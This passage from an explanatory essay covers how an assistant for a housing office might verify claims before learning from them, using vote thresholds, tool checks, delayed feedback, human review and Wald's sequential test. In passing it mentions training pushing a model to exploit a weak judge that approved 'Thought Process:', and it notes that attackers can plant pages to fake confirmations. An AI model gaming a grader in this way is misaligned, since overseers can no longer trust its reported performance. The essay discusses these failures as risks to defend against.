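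*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes learning only from strong majorities, because voting amplifies noise when agreement is weak. This would not catch a mistake that the model makes confidently every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking answers with a tool before counting the votes. Gupta and Joshi report that this beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25 to 39 percent of the answers that passed the check were right. The method worked when passing the check gave an answer's vote more weight, but throwing out answers that failed made the results worse. This is direct evidence that dropping whatever fails a weak check can do more harm than using the check as a hint. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted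 that the field still lacked a formal account of when these votes are reliable.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims that nobody can check today will be easy to check next month. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether an agent can learn from such delayed feedback without changing its weights. The agent worked as a bank's customer assistant in a benchmark with 97 tasks, about 700 policy documents and a simulated customer. After each conversation, a program compared the bank's database with the correct final state.

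The agent received two kinds of feedback. One showed only whether it had succeeded or failed, like a customer confirming that a problem is solved. The other also listed the actions that would have worked after a failure, as a colleague's review might. The agent wrote its lessons only after the feedback arrived, so a confident mistake during a conversation could not enter its memory. If it failed and received only the first kind, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead.

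Each agent attempted every task four times, starting with an empty memory.

| Model and feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdict | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 |

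The improvement appeared between attempts, as expected if memory caused it. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. But lessons from the agent's own successes were more dependable. The agent with only verdicts repeated a success on the next attempt 88 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the agent with corrections.

The notes that Claude Sonnet 5 made from corrections also helped another model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 percent of attempts when it read them, a higher rate than with its own notes.

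These results come from favourable conditions. The agents repeated the same tasks in different conversations, and the experiment did not test new kinds of task. Each version ran once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The feedback was also complete and always correct, and a city would get much less of it. A resident the assistant sent to the wrong building might complain or just go home, and if the assistant counted silence as success, it would learn the wrong address more firmly.

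Forecasts have cleaner outcomes. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the assistant gives a 70 percent chance that the waiting list will be shorter by spring, its penalty is 0.09 if that happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. When the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

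which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The model therefore does best by giving its honest probability.

Developers can use this score as a reward without waiting for spring, by training on events whose outcomes are already known but came after the model's original training data ends. They have to block any search result from after the forecast date, or the model can look up the answer. They also need many events, since a well-judged forecast of 70 percent will still miss three times in ten. A model learns less from events that share a cause than from the same number of independent ones, because one recession can settle hundreds of economic questions at once. This training teaches a model to weigh evidence, but it does not settle the claim about this spring's waiting list any sooner.

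### Asking a person

A clerk at the housing office could confirm the ramp by looking out of the window. If reviewing a candidate takes two minutes on average, the 693 candidates per 1,000 messages left without a verdict in the middle estimate would take 23 hours, or about three working days. Much of that time would be wasted on candidates the clerk cannot check, such as whether a resident prefers letters.

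People also make mistakes. The specialists whom Huang and colleagues recruited got about four in ten of the hidden test claims wrong. Someone who approves hundreds of plausible claims a day may also stop reading them closely, and anyone who wants a false claim approved can make this more likely by filling the queue.

Reviewing a well-chosen fraction of the candidates could still help a great deal. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on training with self-generated rewards in which correct answers for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers targeted the problems instead of picking them at random. An operator could rank candidates by how many people an error would reach, how likely the error is and how much it would harm each person. The operator would then review the office's address first, the ramp next and the quietest day in the waiting room much later.

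The conflict check that Metales and Grabenheinrich tested could also send claims, such as a reported move, to a clerk, but it would miss a lie about a new employee.

### Holding a claim until others confirm it

If no clerk is free, the system can store the claim as a separate note, marked as unconfirmed, and wait for other sources. The note must be easy to delete, and the assistant should not repeat it as fact. Otherwise a resident may hear about the move from the assistant and report it back, and the system could mistake that report for another source.

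Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Metales and Grabenheinrich use its thresholds to look for damage to old knowledge, but the test suits confirmations too. The system starts a claim at zero and, for each independent source it consults, adds

ln(probability of this result if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose a source confirms a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.1. Each confirmation then adds ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the log-odds that the claim is true, and each source that does not confirm it adds ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81.

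The operator chooses two error limits. Here the gate should accept at most about 1 percent of false claims (*α*) and reject at most about 20 percent of true ones (*β*). Wald's thresholds are

accept at ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) = ln(0.80/0.01) = 4.38

reject at ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)) = ln(0.20/0.99) = −1.60

| Results from independent sources, in order | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Two confirmations | 3.58 | Keep holding |
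| Three confirmations | 5.38 | Accept |
| One confirmation, one miss, two confirmations | 4.56 | Accept |
| Two misses | −1.62 | Reject |

A site that copies everything repeats a report whether or not it is true, so its copy adds no evidence: ln(1/1) = 0. If the gate counts two copies of a report as independent sources, it will accept the claim on the evidence of a single report. Since a source confirms a false claim 10 percent of the time, the gate would then accept at least 10 percent of false claims, rather than the intended maximum of 1 percent.

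Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading AI judges amount to only about two independent votes. If each independent vote were worth 1.79, unanimous approval from all nine would add about 3.58, which is still below the threshold.

Sources that don't confirm a claim matter as much as those that do. If the system consults 30 sources, ignores every one that doesn't mention the move, and waits for three that do, a false claim has a 59 percent chance of collecting three confirmations by luck. But counting every miss makes obscure facts hard to confirm even when they are true. Most websites have no reason to mention a ramp, so two misses are almost no evidence about whether it exists. The probabilities therefore have to fit the kind of claim and the kind of source.

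These probabilities are also difficult to estimate. If sources actually confirm false claims with probability 0.3, each confirmation adds only ln 2 = 0.69, and the gate needs seven in a row. Someone who can plant pages can push that probability close to 1, and then a confirmation is no evidence of truth. The facts may also change while confirmations accumulate. Three reports that an office opens on Saturdays, collected over a year, may describe hours it has since dropped.

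Even when every assumption holds, the 1 percent limit applies only to the false acceptance rate, the share of false claims that are accepted. If just 10 percent of incoming claims are true, about 10 percent of the accepted ones will still be false.

### Strict confirmation or graded trust

An operator can let the model learn only confirmed claims, or let it use more claims and trust each one according to its evidence.

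The best case for strict confirmation is that weak checks fail in ways that are hard to predict, and training pushes a model toward those failures. The judge that approved "Thought Process:" would have looked acceptable in an ordinary audit, since it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. A model can't easily unlearn unconfirmed claims it was trained on, but it can look up a fact it lacks or send the resident to a clerk. Strict confirmation is also simple to audit, because every item the model has learned comes with evidence that someone can inspect.

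The best case for graded trust is that many useful facts, such as a resident's preferred language and perhaps the ramp, will never have a second source. Weak evidence can also be worth using. The tool improved voting even though most of the answers it approved were wrong. With graded trust, the assistant might answer, "One resident has reported a ramp at the back, but please call to make sure." This requires keeping the evidence next to the claim, which is possible in notes but not in weights, because weights have no field for it.

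How much evidence is enough then depends on what a mistake would cost. If acting on a true claim brings a benefit *b* and acting on a false one does harm *h*, using the claim is worthwhile when

probability true / probability false > *h* / *b*

Suppose a report is as likely to be true as false before anyone checks it. At the rates above, one independent confirmation raises the odds that it is true to 6 to 1, which is plenty for mentioning a ramp with a warning. Now suppose a message tells tenants to pay their rent into a different bank account, and a false one would do 1,000 times as much harm as a true one would do good. Even three independent confirmations would not be enough, because they raise the odds only to 216 to 1.
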